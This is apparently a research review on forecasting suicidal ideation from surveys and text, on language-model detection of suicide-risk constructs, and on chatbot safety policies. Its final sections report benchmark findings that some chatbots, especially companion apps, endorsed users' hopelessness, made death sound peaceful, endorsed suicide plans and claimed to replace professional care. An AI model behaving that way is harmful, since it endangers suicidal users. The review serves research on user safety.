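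Suicidal thoughts can change a great deal within hours. *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation* (Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 54 adults with a recent attempt answered four surveys a day for four weeks. About a third of their ratings differed from the previous one by at least a standard deviation.

Repeated surveys can answer two questions that a single survey mixes together. Suppose that Anna usually feels like a burden and often thinks about suicide, while Ben rarely does either. Comparing them shows that burdensomeness and ideation go together. It doesn't show whether Anna is more likely to have suicidal thoughts tomorrow if she feels like more of a burden than usual today, which is what a chatbot that talks to her every evening would need to know. To separate the two questions, researchers split each person's rating into their own average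 and the day's difference from it:

ideation tomorrow = a + b₁ × (the person's average burdensomeness) + b₂ × (today's burdensomeness − the person's average) + b₃ × (ideation today)

The first coefficient compares people, and the second tracks changes within a person. The third accounts for how suicidal thoughts tend to continue from one day to the next. Without that adjustment, burdensomeness could appear to predict tomorrow's ideation only because it is correlated with today's.

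Studies disagree about how much of the variation in suicidal ideation comes from change within people rather than differences between them. *Digital phenotypes* followed 82 adults for three weeks and found that differences between people accounted for 67 percent of the variation in active ideation. *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect* (Porras-Segovia, Pérez-Balaguer and colleagues, 2026) followed 99 high-risk outpatients in Madrid for six months and found that such differences accounted for only 17 percent of the variation in ideation. Part of the gap may arise because the Madrid app rotated through 34 questions, five of them about ideation, to avoid tiring people. Some of the apparent change from day to day may therefore reflect a change of question. Even with the rotation, patients answered only about 29 percent of the time.

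The Madrid study found that suicidal ideation was higher when people reported more negative emotion or more interpersonal difficulties. The study was meant to find short-term predictors, but this result is not a forecast because ideation and these factors were measured at the same time.

### What predicts ideation hours or a day ahead

Forecasts of ideation have had mixed results. The table includes four groups from the review by Kivelä and colleagues and three from later studies.

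| People | Time to the next measurement | What predicted later ideation |
|---|---|---|
| 74 psychiatric inpatients | an hour or two | burdensomeness and hopelessness, but not thwarted belongingness |
| 54 adults with a recent attempt | a few hours | neither hopelessness, loneliness nor burdensomeness |
| 36 psychiatric inpatients | a few hours | neither hopelessness nor loneliness |
| 79 adults in the Netherlands | about four hours | hopelessness, but not loneliness or burdensomeness |
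| 34 adolescents with past suicidal thoughts or behavior | one day | neither connectedness nor burdensomeness |
| 37 adults in intensive therapy | one day | neither burdensomeness nor thwarted belongingness |
| 791 Australian adults with ideation | one day | burdensomeness, but only weakly |

In almost all of these groups, the same constructs were clearly related to ideation measured at the same time or on the same day. Perhaps they affect ideation quickly and the effect fades within hours. The short-lived link between defeat and entrapment fits this explanation. But the groups in the table also differed in how ill they were and in which questions they answered, so the pattern could have another cause. Even the result for the 74 inpatients is somewhat uncertain, because a second analysis, apparently of the same patients, found that burdensomeness predicted later ideation but hopelessness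 did not.

The Dutch study, *Examining contemporaneous and temporal associations of real-time suicidal ideation using network analysis* (Kivelä, Fried and colleagues, 2024), estimated how each state was related to the others, both in the same survey and from one survey to the next, while holding the remaining states constant. In the same survey, passive ideation correlated with hopelessness (0.16), loneliness (0.11) and burdensomeness (0.09). These correlations are small, partly because the three states overlap and each figure counts only what that state adds. Passive ideation in one survey was the best predictor of passive ideation in the next, with a coefficient of 0.30.

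Capability also predicted passive ideation a few hours later, which in turn predicted active ideation. Nothing in the theories implies that capability leads to ideation. When measured in the same survey, capability and active ideation had a correlation of 0.69, far higher than any of the other figures. People's answers about whether they could attempt suicide probably depend partly on how much they want to at that moment. This supports the suspicion, raised by tests of the three-step theory, that some measures of capability partly measure ideation.

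*Daily Meaning in Life Buffers the Within‐Person Relationships Between Perceived Burdensomeness* (Cenkner, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows the sharpest contrast between comparing people and following one person. It tracked the 37 adults in intensive therapy for three weeks and measured how long their suicidal thoughts lasted the next day, on a scale from 0 to 5. People whose average burdensomeness was one standard deviation higher scored 0.27 points higher. When a person felt like more of a burden than usual, the next day's score hardly changed (−0.02, 95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04). The coefficient for an unusual change in belongingness was zero, and the coefficient for the current day's suicidal thoughts was 0.14.

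Cenkner and colleagues also asked people each evening how well they had understood their life's meaning that day, which is close to the three-step theory's idea of connectedness to a purpose. They report that meaning weakened the link between burdensomeness and the next day's ideation. However, their coefficients imply that feeling like more of a burden predicted a rise in ideation of about 0.07 points after days with one standard deviation less meaning than usual, but a fall of about 0.11 points after days with one standard deviation more. None of the theories gives a reason to expect the fall, so this result needs a larger study before a chatbot relies on it.

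The largest test comes from the LifeTrack project at the Australian National University, in which 791 adults with recent suicidal ideation completed two to seven daily surveys. Burdensomeness was strongly related to how often people thought about suicide on the same day, but only weakly related to how often they did the next day. The link was stronger in middle-aged people than in younger ones, and in people who lived with others than in those who lived alone. Someone who lives with family may have more occasions to feel like a burden on them.

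ANU calls the weak next-day result inconsistent with Joiner's theory. That seems too strong, because the theory doesn't specify how long burdensomeness takes to cause ideation. If it takes minutes, a daily survey will record both on the same day, and burdensomeness will predict little about ideation the next day. But ANU's practical conclusion, that measuring burdensomeness repeatedly may not help to assess or monitor risk, holds either way. A dated record of a user's remarks about being a burden, like the one in the first section's example, may help a chatbot understand the user, but there is little evidence that it would help to forecast the user's thoughts the next day.

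### Why so few studies forecast attempts

A model can forecast the next day's ideation fairly well if people answer enough survey questions. Czyz, King and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological Momentary Assessments and Passive Sensing*, followed 102 people aged 18 to 25 for eight weeks after they visited an emergency department for suicidal thoughts or an attempt. Participants answered four surveys a day and wore a wristband that recorded heart rate, steps and sleep. Survey topics included hopelessness, burdensomeness, closeness to others, mood, coping and ideation.

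| Information in the model | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | 0.84 | 77% | 80% |
| Surveys, without questions about suicidal thoughts | 0.76 | 70% | 75% |
| Wristband | 0.56 | 59% | 50% |

Recent ideation was the strongest predictor. The second row may matter more for a chatbot, because it suggests that other states can give some warning when a person hasn't mentioned suicide. Adding the wristband data to the surveys did not improve prediction.

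Part of this accuracy probably comes from differences between people. The model used each person's running averages, so it could do well by recognizing who often thinks about suicide, even if it was worse at identifying the days when a given person does.

The survey model is about as accurate as the illustrative test, which had 80 percent sensitivity and specificity. Because these young people reported ideation on a third of days, about two thirds of the model's warnings would be right. At the same accuracy, 0.4 percent of warnings of an attempt in a single week would be right. The model's success in predicting ideation therefore does not show how well it would predict attempts, and Czyz and colleagues leave that question to future research.

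Daily surveys rarely record enough attempts to show how accurately, or how far ahead, one can be forecast. In *Digital phenotypes*, 72 of the 82 participants agreed to report any attempts each week for a year. Only 36 provided enough data to analyze, and 7 of them attempted suicide. Attempts were more common among people whose ideation was more intense and more changeable. This fits the idea that sharp swings in ideation are dangerous, but 7 people are too few to separate the effect of the swings from that of the intensity. The attempt rate was also probably inflated, because anyone who reported an attempt was counted, while people without one were counted only if they stayed until the end of the year.

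One way around the shortage is to count more kinds of behavior. Rogers's *A Real-Time Evaluation of Within-Person and Between-Person Risk for Suicidal Behaviors* surveyed 237 high-risk adults six times a day and included plans and preparations as well as attempts. This gives the analysis more events, but plans are far more common than attempts and did not predict them in the British cohort described earlier.

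Another way is to use a very large sample. Among 18,684 adults in Swedish psychiatric emergency care, more severe ideation and past suicidal behavior on the Columbia scale predicted death by suicide, even within a week or a month. According to the Columbia meta-analysis, this was the first such result over so short a period. But suicide within a week is so rare that almost everyone with a high score must have survived that week.

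### What LifeTrack may settle

The LifeTrack study's main purpose is to find out who moves from suicidal ideation to an attempt. Earlier studies either relied on people's memories or followed fewer than 70 people, according to Batterham, Gendi and colleagues (2023) in *Understanding suicidal transitions in Australian adults*. Between July and October 2023, LifeTrack recruited 923 adults from the general population who had thought about suicide in the previous 30 days. They answer a survey every six months for three years, and daily surveys for one week each year.

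The project tests all three theories on the same people, a comparison that earlier research lacked. Its questionnaires cover belongingness, burdensomeness, fearlessness about death, hopelessness, defeat, entrapment, impulsivity and exposure to other people's suicidal behavior. The project will also test whether people whose ideation, distress or burdensomeness varies more from day to day are more likely to attempt suicide. Because many participants were not in treatment, the results should apply to chatbot users better than results from hospital patients do.

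ANU has not yet listed a paper about which of these constructs predict attempts. In one paper, people who slept badly at the start had more severe ideation a year later, but not six months later. The delay could be real or due to chance. The 836 adults in the three-cohort study may also come from LifeTrack, which Batterham leads. If they do, the project's first finding about later attempts concerns the overall severity of ideation, not a construct from any of the three theories.

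Even LifeTrack may be too small for some of its questions. *The LifeTrack Project* (2025) puts the share of adults with ideation who attempt suicide at 5 to 20 percent, which would mean about 46 to 185 people in this group. About half of the participants had attempted suicide before they joined, and a past attempt makes another more likely, so first attempts, which the ideation-to-action theories most need to explain, will probably make up less than half of the total.

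## Can a language model recognize these constructs in what people write?

In almost every study so far, researchers learned how people felt by asking them. A chatbot can ask too, but it usually has to infer a user's state from whatever the user writes. Language models now agree fairly well with human readers about which remarks express hopelessness or the sense of being a burden. There is much less evidence that those readers correctly judge how the writer feels.

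### From a sentence to an attempt

Suppose a user writes, "They'd all get on better without me." Treating this as a warning of a suicide attempt requires a chatbot to make three inferences: that the remark expresses perceived burdensomeness, that the user really believes it and isn't just sulking after an argument, and that people who feel this way are more likely to attempt suicide.

Researchers need to test each link separately. To test whether a model labels sentences correctly, they can compare its labels with those of trained readers. To test whether a label matches the writer's state, they need the writer's own answers to a measure such as the Interpersonal Needs Questionnaire. To test whether that state predicts behavior, they have to follow people over time, and most constructs predict attempts poorly even when people have answered direct questions about them.

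A model will miss people who never express a belief in writing, as well as people whose remarks it fails to recognize. Suppose 200 users strongly believe that they are a burden, and half of them ever write something that shows it. A model that recognizes 90 percent of such remarks will find 90 of the 200 people. Its sensitivity is 90 percent for the remark but only 45 percent for the belief, and a test on labeled sentences would measure only its sensitivity for the remark.

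### How researchers label posts and chats

In *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces Through the Lens of Interpersonal Theory* (2026), Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the constructs of Joiner's theory in 59,607 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. They trained classifiers on other collections of text, such as messages that people had labeled as lonely or not lonely, then used them to pick out forum posts that might show loneliness, a lack of mutual love, self-hate or the sense of being a liability. For self-hate, the team had to start from hate speech, which is mostly about other people, so psychologists on the team later removed phrases that were hostile toward others.

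The team also listed key phrases for each construct and used a small language model to turn every post and phrase into a vector, a list of 384 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of a post's vector u and a phrase's vector v is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The team gave a post a label if its score passed 0.60, a cutoff they chose by trial and error. The score for thwarted belongingness was the average of the scores for loneliness and lack of love, and the score for burdensomeness was the average of the scores for self-hate and liability. Capability had its own list of phrases.

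By this method, 13.7 percent of the posts expressed thwarted belongingness, 5.8 percent burdensomeness, 3.3 percent capability and 2.5 percent all three. These shares are surprisingly low for a suicide forum if the interpersonal theory is right about what causes suicidal thoughts. Many writers may have felt like a burden but written about something else, or the cutoff may have been too strict. In either case, the lack of a label on a post is weak evidence that the construct didn't apply to its writer.

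The paper reports that its classifiers were 87 to 95 percent accurate, but an earlier version, *Interpersonal Theory of Suicide as a Lens to Examine Suicidal Ideation* (2025), shows that these figures come from the outside collections, not from the forum. To check the forum labels, one coauthor read 50 posts for each label and agreed with 88 percent of the labels for both thwarted belongingness and burdensomeness, 80 percent for capability and 74 percent for all three together. With only 50 posts, the true figure behind an 88 percent result could be anywhere from about 76 to 95 percent. The coauthor also seems to have read only posts that had received the label, so the check can't show how many posts the method missed.

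The capability label partly measures ideation and planning, because its key phrases included "serious levels of suicidal intent" and the names of suicide methods. About three quarters of the posts with this label also had the other two. If the three labels were unrelated, about 16 posts would have had all of them, but 1,508 did. The paper's finding that the highest-risk posts often mention plans and methods is therefore partly a result of how the label was defined.

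One of the posts given as examples of all three factors is by a person who wants help overcoming a fear of death, which had made them hesitate in two attempts. In Joiner's theory, capability means having less of that fear. A similarity score can detect that a post is about fearing death, but apparently can't always distinguish a writer who has the fear from one who has lost it.

In *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats integrating machine learning*, Grimland, Benatov and colleagues (2024) studied 17,654 real chats from an Israeli online crisis service. Volunteers had marked about 17 percent as suicidal. The team built a lexicon of phrases that express risk factors, drawing on theories, questionnaires and 200 of the chats marked suicidal. The lexicon has more than 4,000 phrases in 20 categories, according to *SAGE* (2026), a later project that used it. Some phrases are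 protective, such as "I feel people care for me" in the category for thwarted belongingness.

Grimland and colleagues then trained a language model to predict the lexicon's categories before training it to recognize suicidal chats. With this extra step, the model caught 78.3 percent of suicidal chats, up from 72.9 percent without it. About 69 percent of the chats it flagged were suicidal in both cases. The area under the curve stayed at 0.92, so the theory-based training helped at the chosen cutoff but did not make the model better at ranking chats by risk.

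Expressions of hopelessness had the strongest association with the suicidal label (odds ratio 2.1), followed by past attempts (1.7), self-harm (1.4) and thwarted belongingness (1.3). Hopelessness was already informative in the first fifth of a chat. Mentions of bullying made the label less likely (0.8), presumably because many people contact the service about bullying. Among people who aren't already seeking help, mentions of bullying might well make the label more likely, so a chatbot can't simply use the same odds ratios.

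This study tests only whether the model can match a volunteer's judgment that the caller had expressed ideation, not whether it can predict what the caller did later. When three psychologists rechecked 600 of the chats, their agreement with the volunteers had a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the model's apparent errors are therefore probably chats on which people would disagree too.

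The detector in *Design of a conversational agent to support people on suicide risk* (Manso Vázquez, Ramírez Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what a chatbot would need. It belongs to VisIA, a Spanish project that is developing a screening chatbot, and labels each phrase as the user types. The team gave Llama 3 8B, a small language model, a description of the theories and 10 to 20 example phrases for each construct. They tested it on 80 phrases, of which 50 expressed one of six constructs and 30 were neutral. In one run, it labeled 90 percent of them correctly. The examples mattered, since average precision was 89 percent with them and 77 percent without. (Precision is the machine-learning name for positive predictive value, and recall is the name for sensitivity.)

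This is also an easy test of the link from sentence to label. The test phrases were written to psychiatrists' instructions, so they were probably clearer than what a distressed teenager would type. Each construct had only eight or nine phrases, so a single mistake lowers its recall by 11 to 13 percentage points. The detector also had trouble telling psychological pain from hopelessness, and it assigns only one label even when a phrase expresses both. This matters because the project draws on the three-step theory, which depends on the combination of the two.

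### What people put into words

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Risk Prediction*, tested a wider range of factors. They trained models to find 24 risk and protective factors in 1,635 social media posts by 153 people, with annotators' labels as the standard. They report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table lists some of their results beside those for the Reddit forum and VisIA. The columns aren't comparable because the texts and tests differed so much.

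| Construct or factor | Shimgekar and colleagues: reader agreed | Manso Vázquez and colleagues: F1 | Hu and colleagues: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | – | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Psychological pain | – | 0.82 | – |
| Perceived burdensomeness | 88% | 0.88 | – |
| Thwarted belongingness or poor social support | 88% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Capability | 80% | dropped | – |
| Means of suicide | – | – | 0.73 |
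| Past self-harm, suicidal thoughts or attempt | – | – | 0.59 |
| Exposure to others' suicide | – | – | 0.32 |
| Meaning in life | – | – | 0.13 |

Language models recognize hopelessness and burdensomeness well, probably because both are beliefs and people state beliefs in ordinary words. Models should recognize feeling trapped about as well, but there is less evidence that they do. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of ways to instruct language models, used entrapment in a worked example about finding signs of a suicidal crisis in posts. A writer may express a wish to escape without believing that escape is impossible. For example, someone who writes "I have to get out of this house" may already have plans to move out.

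Fearlessness about death and tolerance for pain are much harder to detect, because people have little reason to mention them. The VisIA detector found capability so rarely that the team dropped it as a separate label and treated it as part of active suicidal ideation. Merging the two may be practical for screening, but it loses the distinction between wanting to die and being able to make an attempt, which is the main idea of the theories the project started from.

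Varadarajan and colleagues kept capability and scored how closely people's writing resembled a set of example sentences, such as "I've been through so many injuries that pain doesn't bother me as much." A retired boxer could write this without being distressed, and he might have the high pain tolerance that the theory describes. But most people with a high pain tolerance will never write anything like this sentence, so a low score is weak evidence that someone lacks that tolerance.

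A language model can recognize access to means well when a person mentions it (F1 of 0.73). But a user who has access and never mentions it looks the same in text as one who has none. This is a serious gap because, of the three kinds of capability, practical capability had the most promising results in tests of the three-step theory.

Recognition was worst for reasons for living, partly because people often mention a purpose to say they have lost it. *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026), which uses the same names for its factors, instructs its model to count only a purpose the writer still holds onto and to ignore "despairing rhetorical statements". For example, asking what the point of living is doesn't name a reason to live.

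The same instructions treat a wish not to burden others as a sense of responsibility, which Hu and colleagues class as protective. In Joiner's theory, a remark such as "I don't want to be a burden on my kids" would more likely suggest perceived burdensomeness. It could well reflect both, if a father stays alive for his children while believing he makes their lives harder. A system that has to classify the remark as either protective or a sign of risk will miss part of its meaning.

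Hu and colleagues also wanted people to be able to check the system's judgments. One part of it quotes the phrases that support its rating of overall risk, and these matched the annotators' choices fairly well (F1 0.76). A separate part assigns the 24 factors. It scores every sentence for every factor and gives the post the highest score that any of its sentences received:

score of a factor for the post = max over sentences (score of the factor for that sentence)

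This makes each factor traceable to a sentence, but if the system misreads one sentence, it can wrongly assign a factor to the whole post. The system assigned an average of 3.5 factors per post, compared with 2.9 for the annotators, and got the complete set right for only 19 percent of posts.

A quoted passage helps a reader catch a bad label, but a label can fit the passage and still be wrong about the writer. Hu and colleagues say that their factors are stand-ins for the constructs of the three-step theory, not measurements of them.

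### Is the label true of the writer?

The main weakness of this research is that the labels nearly always come from someone other than the writer. In *An Annotated Dataset for Explainable Interpersonal Risk Factors of Mental Disturbance* (2023), for example, annotators marked each post 0 or 1 for thwarted belongingness and for burdensomeness, following guidelines based on the Interpersonal Needs Questionnaire. People answer that questionnaire about themselves, whereas an annotator with a single post must guess how a stranger would answer. Two annotators can make the same wrong guess, and a model trained on their labels will learn to make it too.

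Some tests involve no human judgment. In *BEACON-SP*, Davaslioglu, Conger and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps clinicians search patient records by turning each record into a network that links diagnoses, medications and life events to constructs from the three-step theory and O'Connor's model. A clinician can then ask, for instance, how a patient's risks compare with their protective factors. The team tested the system on synthetic records of veterans, and a language model graded its answers to 1,500 questions about 100 patients.

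When the grader checked answers against the original record, the theory-based system scored lower than an ordinary text search on factual accuracy (0.23 against 0.42, out of 1) but higher on clinical relevance (0.36 against 0.19). Davaslioglu and colleagues considered this check unfair because the network's constructs don't appear in the records. They had the grader also check each answer against the material the system had retrieved, and it then preferred the theory-based system in 76 percent of comparisons.

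The objection is understandable, but the new procedure allows an inferred construct to count as evidence for itself. If the network wrongly linked a patient to entrapment, an answer that mentioned entrapment would look well supported. Neither procedure could test whether a construct applied to a patient, because the patients were not real. The study shows that the theories can organize a record, which may help a busy clinician, but it does not test any of the three links.

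Research on depression has run into a related problem called criterion contamination, in which the text a model reads overlaps with the standard its ratings are judged against. The model can then score well because the same information appears in both. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) therefore also compared models' ratings with participants' answers to a separate self-report questionnaire. Studies of suicide constructs rarely include even this check.

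In *Apologies in Crisis*, Ishikawa, Oyama and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few tests of the link between writing and the writer's own state. They recruited 120 Japanese students for a computer game in which each student played with two apparent teammates, both controlled by a program. In one group, the program made the student look like the weakest player and sent increasingly critical messages. In the other, the student did well and received encouragement. After each round, the students wrote to their teammates and rated how much of a burden they felt. The analysis covered 81 students, mainly because 38 others had seen through the deception.

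Students in the criticized group apologized in 34 percent of their messages, compared with 2 percent in the encouraged group. Across both groups, the rate of apology correlated at 0.69 with the students' own ratings of burdensomeness. That correlation is inflated because the experiment had pushed the two groups apart on both measures. Within the criticized group, the link was weaker but still there (a standardized coefficient of 0.46), and in the encouraged group it was not significant. Students' sense of belonging did not help to predict apologies once the analysis included burdensomeness.

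People who feel like a burden seem to show it in what they write, at least when someone has just made them feel that way. But letting down a team in a letter-matching game is very different from believing that your family would be better off without you, and Ishikawa and colleagues caution that apologies don't directly indicate suicide risk.

Few studies connect a person's writing to anything that happens later. In *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation* (2025), Shimgekar's group also trained a model to use Reddit users' earlier posts elsewhere to distinguish 500 people who eventually posted on the suicide forum from 500 who had never joined a mental health forum. Psychologists read the histories of 150 of the eventual posters and found no explicit suicidal content in 87 percent of those histories.

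The model was right 84 percent of the time when it used only a person's own posts, and 90 percent when it also used posts by people prominent in that person's network. Adding the person's comments to their own posts lowered accuracy to 79 percent, so more text isn't always better. The 84 percent figure is more relevant to chatbots because they don't normally have access to a user's social network.

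These results are weaker evidence of early warning than they seem. On average, the last ordinary post came only about a day and a half before the first post on the suicide forum. The comparison group had avoided mental health forums, so the model may have learned to recognize general distress. Half of the sample were eventual posters, and if the true share were 1 in 100, even the better model would be wrong about more than nine in ten of the people it flagged. The outcome was also a first disclosure on a forum, and someone who posts there for the first time may have been suicidal for years. Posting may also be a step toward safety.

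### Indirect remarks

*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice suicidal thoughts that a person only hints at. The researchers used GPT-4 to write DeepSuiMind, a dataset of about 1,200 messages that combine a subtle association between oneself and death with a distorted way of thinking and a source of stress such as debt. One message compares life to a long film that the speaker isn't sure they want to see the end of. Eight models replied to the messages, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply was appropriate. Among other conditions, an appropriate reply had to encourage the person to seek support.

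| Model | Hinted ideation | Hinted ideation, with a cue | Explicit ideation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% | 92% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 62% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31% | 56% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12% | 34% | 66% |

The cue was a statement that the other person seemed to be going through something difficult, with an instruction to respond carefully. Li and colleagues conclude from the improvement that the models mainly failed to recognize the hints and could respond well once alerted. That's plausible, but the instruction to respond carefully could have improved the replies without better recognition. The explicit messages were also real Reddit posts, so they differed from the invented ones in more than explicitness.

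A bigger limitation is that all the hinted messages were meant to be suicidal. A model that treated every gloomy remark as a suicidal crisis would score very well on this test, even though people would soon find it exhausting to use. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may do better, although Transluce still found problems with less obvious cases in August 2026.

Idioms are an obvious source of false alarms. Someone who writes "This job will be the death of me" is usually complaining about the job. The VisIA detector processes each phrase without its context, which is fast but removes most of what a person would use to tell an idiom from an expression of suicidal thinking.

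Irony can lead a model to see suicidal thinking where there is none, or to miss it where it exists. On the Reddit forum, Shimgekar and colleagues found a group of posts full of cynicism and dark humor, which was especially common among lonely writers. A joke about dying may be only a joke, or it may be the only way the person can bear to bring the subject up.

Conventions also differ between languages and cultures. Ishikawa and colleagues counted *suimasen* among Japanese apologies, but people also use it every day to get someone's attention or thank them. A rule that treated frequent apologies as a signal of burdensomeness could flag people who are just being polite. Li and colleagues tested only English and warn that suicidal thoughts may take other forms elsewhere. Translating a list of phrases won't solve this, because how often people ordinarily apologize or complain also varies by language.

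Models can also mistake whose distress a text describes, or when it happened. The best evidence for this concerns stress, not suicide. *Identifying Effective Strategies in Prompt Evolution for Stress and Emotion Prediction* (Yi, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 and other models mistook a calm memory of a nervous job interview for present stress. In another case, a model missed a writer's own distress because the post was about a friend's troubles. In the paper's own experiments, instructions to separate past from current distress were among the changes that accompanied better results.

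The friend's case shows why a chatbot can't ignore talk about other people. A woman who writes about her brother's suicide may be grieving, worried about another relative, or thinking about suicide herself. DeepSuiMind counts reflections on other people's deaths as one way of hinting at suicidal ideation. Exposure to suicide is also a volitional moderator in O'Connor's model, and it was one of the factors that Hu and colleagues' system was worst at detecting.

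Fiction makes the problem worse, because a label can describe the text accurately but be wrong about the person who wrote it. A novelist who asks for help with a despairing monologue has written expressions of hopelessness that don't reflect any real person's feelings. A teenager in a role-play may put their own feelings into a character's lines, and the words could be much the same as the novelist's. Li and colleagues reproduce part of a real conversation in which a role-play chatbot missed a suicidal teenager's farewell.

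## What do chatbots act on now, and do theory labels improve their replies?

Recognizing that a user feels like a burden helps only if it improves the chatbot's reply. Public rules for chatbots mostly concern suicidal thoughts that a user expresses, with stronger measures when the danger seems serious or imminent, and hardly depend on constructs like perceived burdensomeness. In the most direct experiment so far, labels from the interpersonal theory did not reduce problems in the replies of any of the eight models, and increased them in four.

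### What company rules and laws respond to

According to an undated Anthropic protocol, automated systems on Claude.ai look for signs that a user may be thinking about suicide or self-harm. If they find any, the site shows a banner with crisis services for the user's region. The banner also appears for fiction that centers on suicide, so the systems don't have to determine whether a despairing monologue expresses the writer's own feelings. This seems sensible, because a novelist can easily ignore a banner.

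When someone reports a worrying case to Anthropic, the company uses a different standard. It assesses how specific and imminent the risk is, which means looking at plans and timing.

Anthropic described the detector in a December 2025 post as a small AI model that scans conversations as they happen. Claude's replies depend on separate training and instructions. The company tests those replies on clearly dangerous requests, harmless questions and ambiguous messages, including indirect expressions of distress. In longer test conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of scenarios, up from 56 percent for Opus 4.1. Newer models have replaced both. Anthropic gives no separate score for users who only hinted at their distress.

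In October 2025, OpenAI set a target for ChatGPT to detect both suicidal thoughts and "aggregate signs that would indicate interest in suicide". This target is broader than OpenAI's 0.15 percent estimate, which counted only explicit signs of planning or intent.

In May 2026, OpenAI extended this to signs that build up over time. A separate model writes safety summaries, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern. In tests where the danger became clear only across several conversations, the rate of safe replies in suicide and self-harm cases rose by 39 percent with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 50 to about 70 percent of replies, or from 20 to about 28 percent.

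OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a stronger measure with a higher threshold. An adult user can choose someone for ChatGPT to notify in a crisis. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, trained reviewers look at the case. The contact receives a short message, without details of the chat, only if the reviewers agree that the concern is serious. Human review should remove some of the false alarms that are unavoidable when the danger is this rare. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

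Of the detection targets in these documents, what OpenAI calls emotional reliance is the closest to one of the theories' constructs. A user who shows it seems attached to ChatGPT at the expense of real relationships, which could overlap with thwarted belongingness. But OpenAI treats it as a separate problem from suicide, and its October 2025 tests score it separately from self-harm intent and requests for self-harm instructions. In the interpersonal theory, having nobody else to talk to would itself make a user more likely to become suicidal.

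Social connection plays a larger part in the replies. Both companies want their chatbots to encourage a suicidal user to contact people they trust, and OpenAI justifies its trusted contact feature by calling social connection one of the most important protective factors. All three theories support this advice, but a chatbot can give it without knowing whether the user is isolated, ashamed or in pain.

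The detailed rules may contain more, since OpenAI describes its taxonomies but does not reproduce them in its posts. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that wants shared industry guidance on suicide and self-injury, notes that chatbots detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways.

The law requires less than the companies say they do. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users to a crisis service, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". New York's 2025 law on AI companions also requires a protocol for detecting such expressions and referring the user to a crisis service. Neither trigger depends on whether the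 user has a plan or how serious the danger is. A user who says every evening that their family would have an easier time without them, but never mentions death, might not trigger either protocol.

### Ideation and planning in 960 simulated conversations

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRROR-Eval, a test of how chatbots reply. A language model played six suicidal people living in Singapore, from a girl of 13 to a widow of 68. Each person had an ideation version, with passive thoughts and no plan, and a planning version, with an explicit plan. Between May and July 2026, the simulated users held 20-turn conversations with eight chatbot configurations through the chatbots' public interfaces. Each version of each person had ten conversations with each configuration, for a total of 960.

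Four configurations were general-purpose chatbots, and four were companion apps, which offer an ongoing relationship with a character. The companion configurations were Replika and three Character.AI characters running on that platform's default model, PipSqueak 2. GPT-5.4 read every transcript and flagged nine kinds of harmful behavior, such as agreeing that the user's situation is hopeless, making death sound peaceful, shaming the user or claiming to replace professional care. A single reply could receive several flags. Each stage's count in the table is the sum of the paper's averages for each kind of behavior.

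| Chatbot | Flags per conversation, ideation | Flags per conversation, planning | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 14.8 | 19.7 | 87% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 10.6 | 21.1 | 85% |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 12.2 | 17.8 | 93% |
| Replika | 6.1 | 18.0 | 77% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.0 | 15.1 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.5 | 3.7 | 36% |
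| GPT-5.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 10% |

Some chatbots responded more safely when users had an explicit plan, while others responded more dangerously. GPT-5.5 had fewer than half as many flags in planning conversations as in ideation conversations, and Gemini had about a third fewer. Grok and the companion apps had many more. The companion apps referred users to crisis help in only 5 percent of ideation conversations and 18 percent of planning conversations, compared with 83 and 97 percent for the general-purpose chatbots. If California's rule applied to these conversations, the companion apps would have broken it in most of them.

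Chatbots that recognized the risk did not always reply well. Grok fully recognized the risk in 85 percent of its conversations, but almost the same share of its conversations had five or more flags. Companion apps often responded without judgment but still agreed with the user's hopeless beliefs.

Part of the increase at the planning stage follows from the definitions. A chatbot can endorse a plan only after the user has described one, so ideation conversations were unlikely to be flagged for this. The scoring rule for recognition could also explain some of the fall in full recognition at planning, for example from 100 to 77 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. A conversation counts as only partly recognized if the chatbot misses a single mention of a plan or an act, and this rule should seldom matter at the ideation stage.

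But the definitions can't explain all of it. A chatbot can claim to replace professional care, or discourage the user from seeking it, whether or not the user has a plan. In companion apps, flags for this behavior increased more than any other kind, from 2.0 to 5.8 per conversation.

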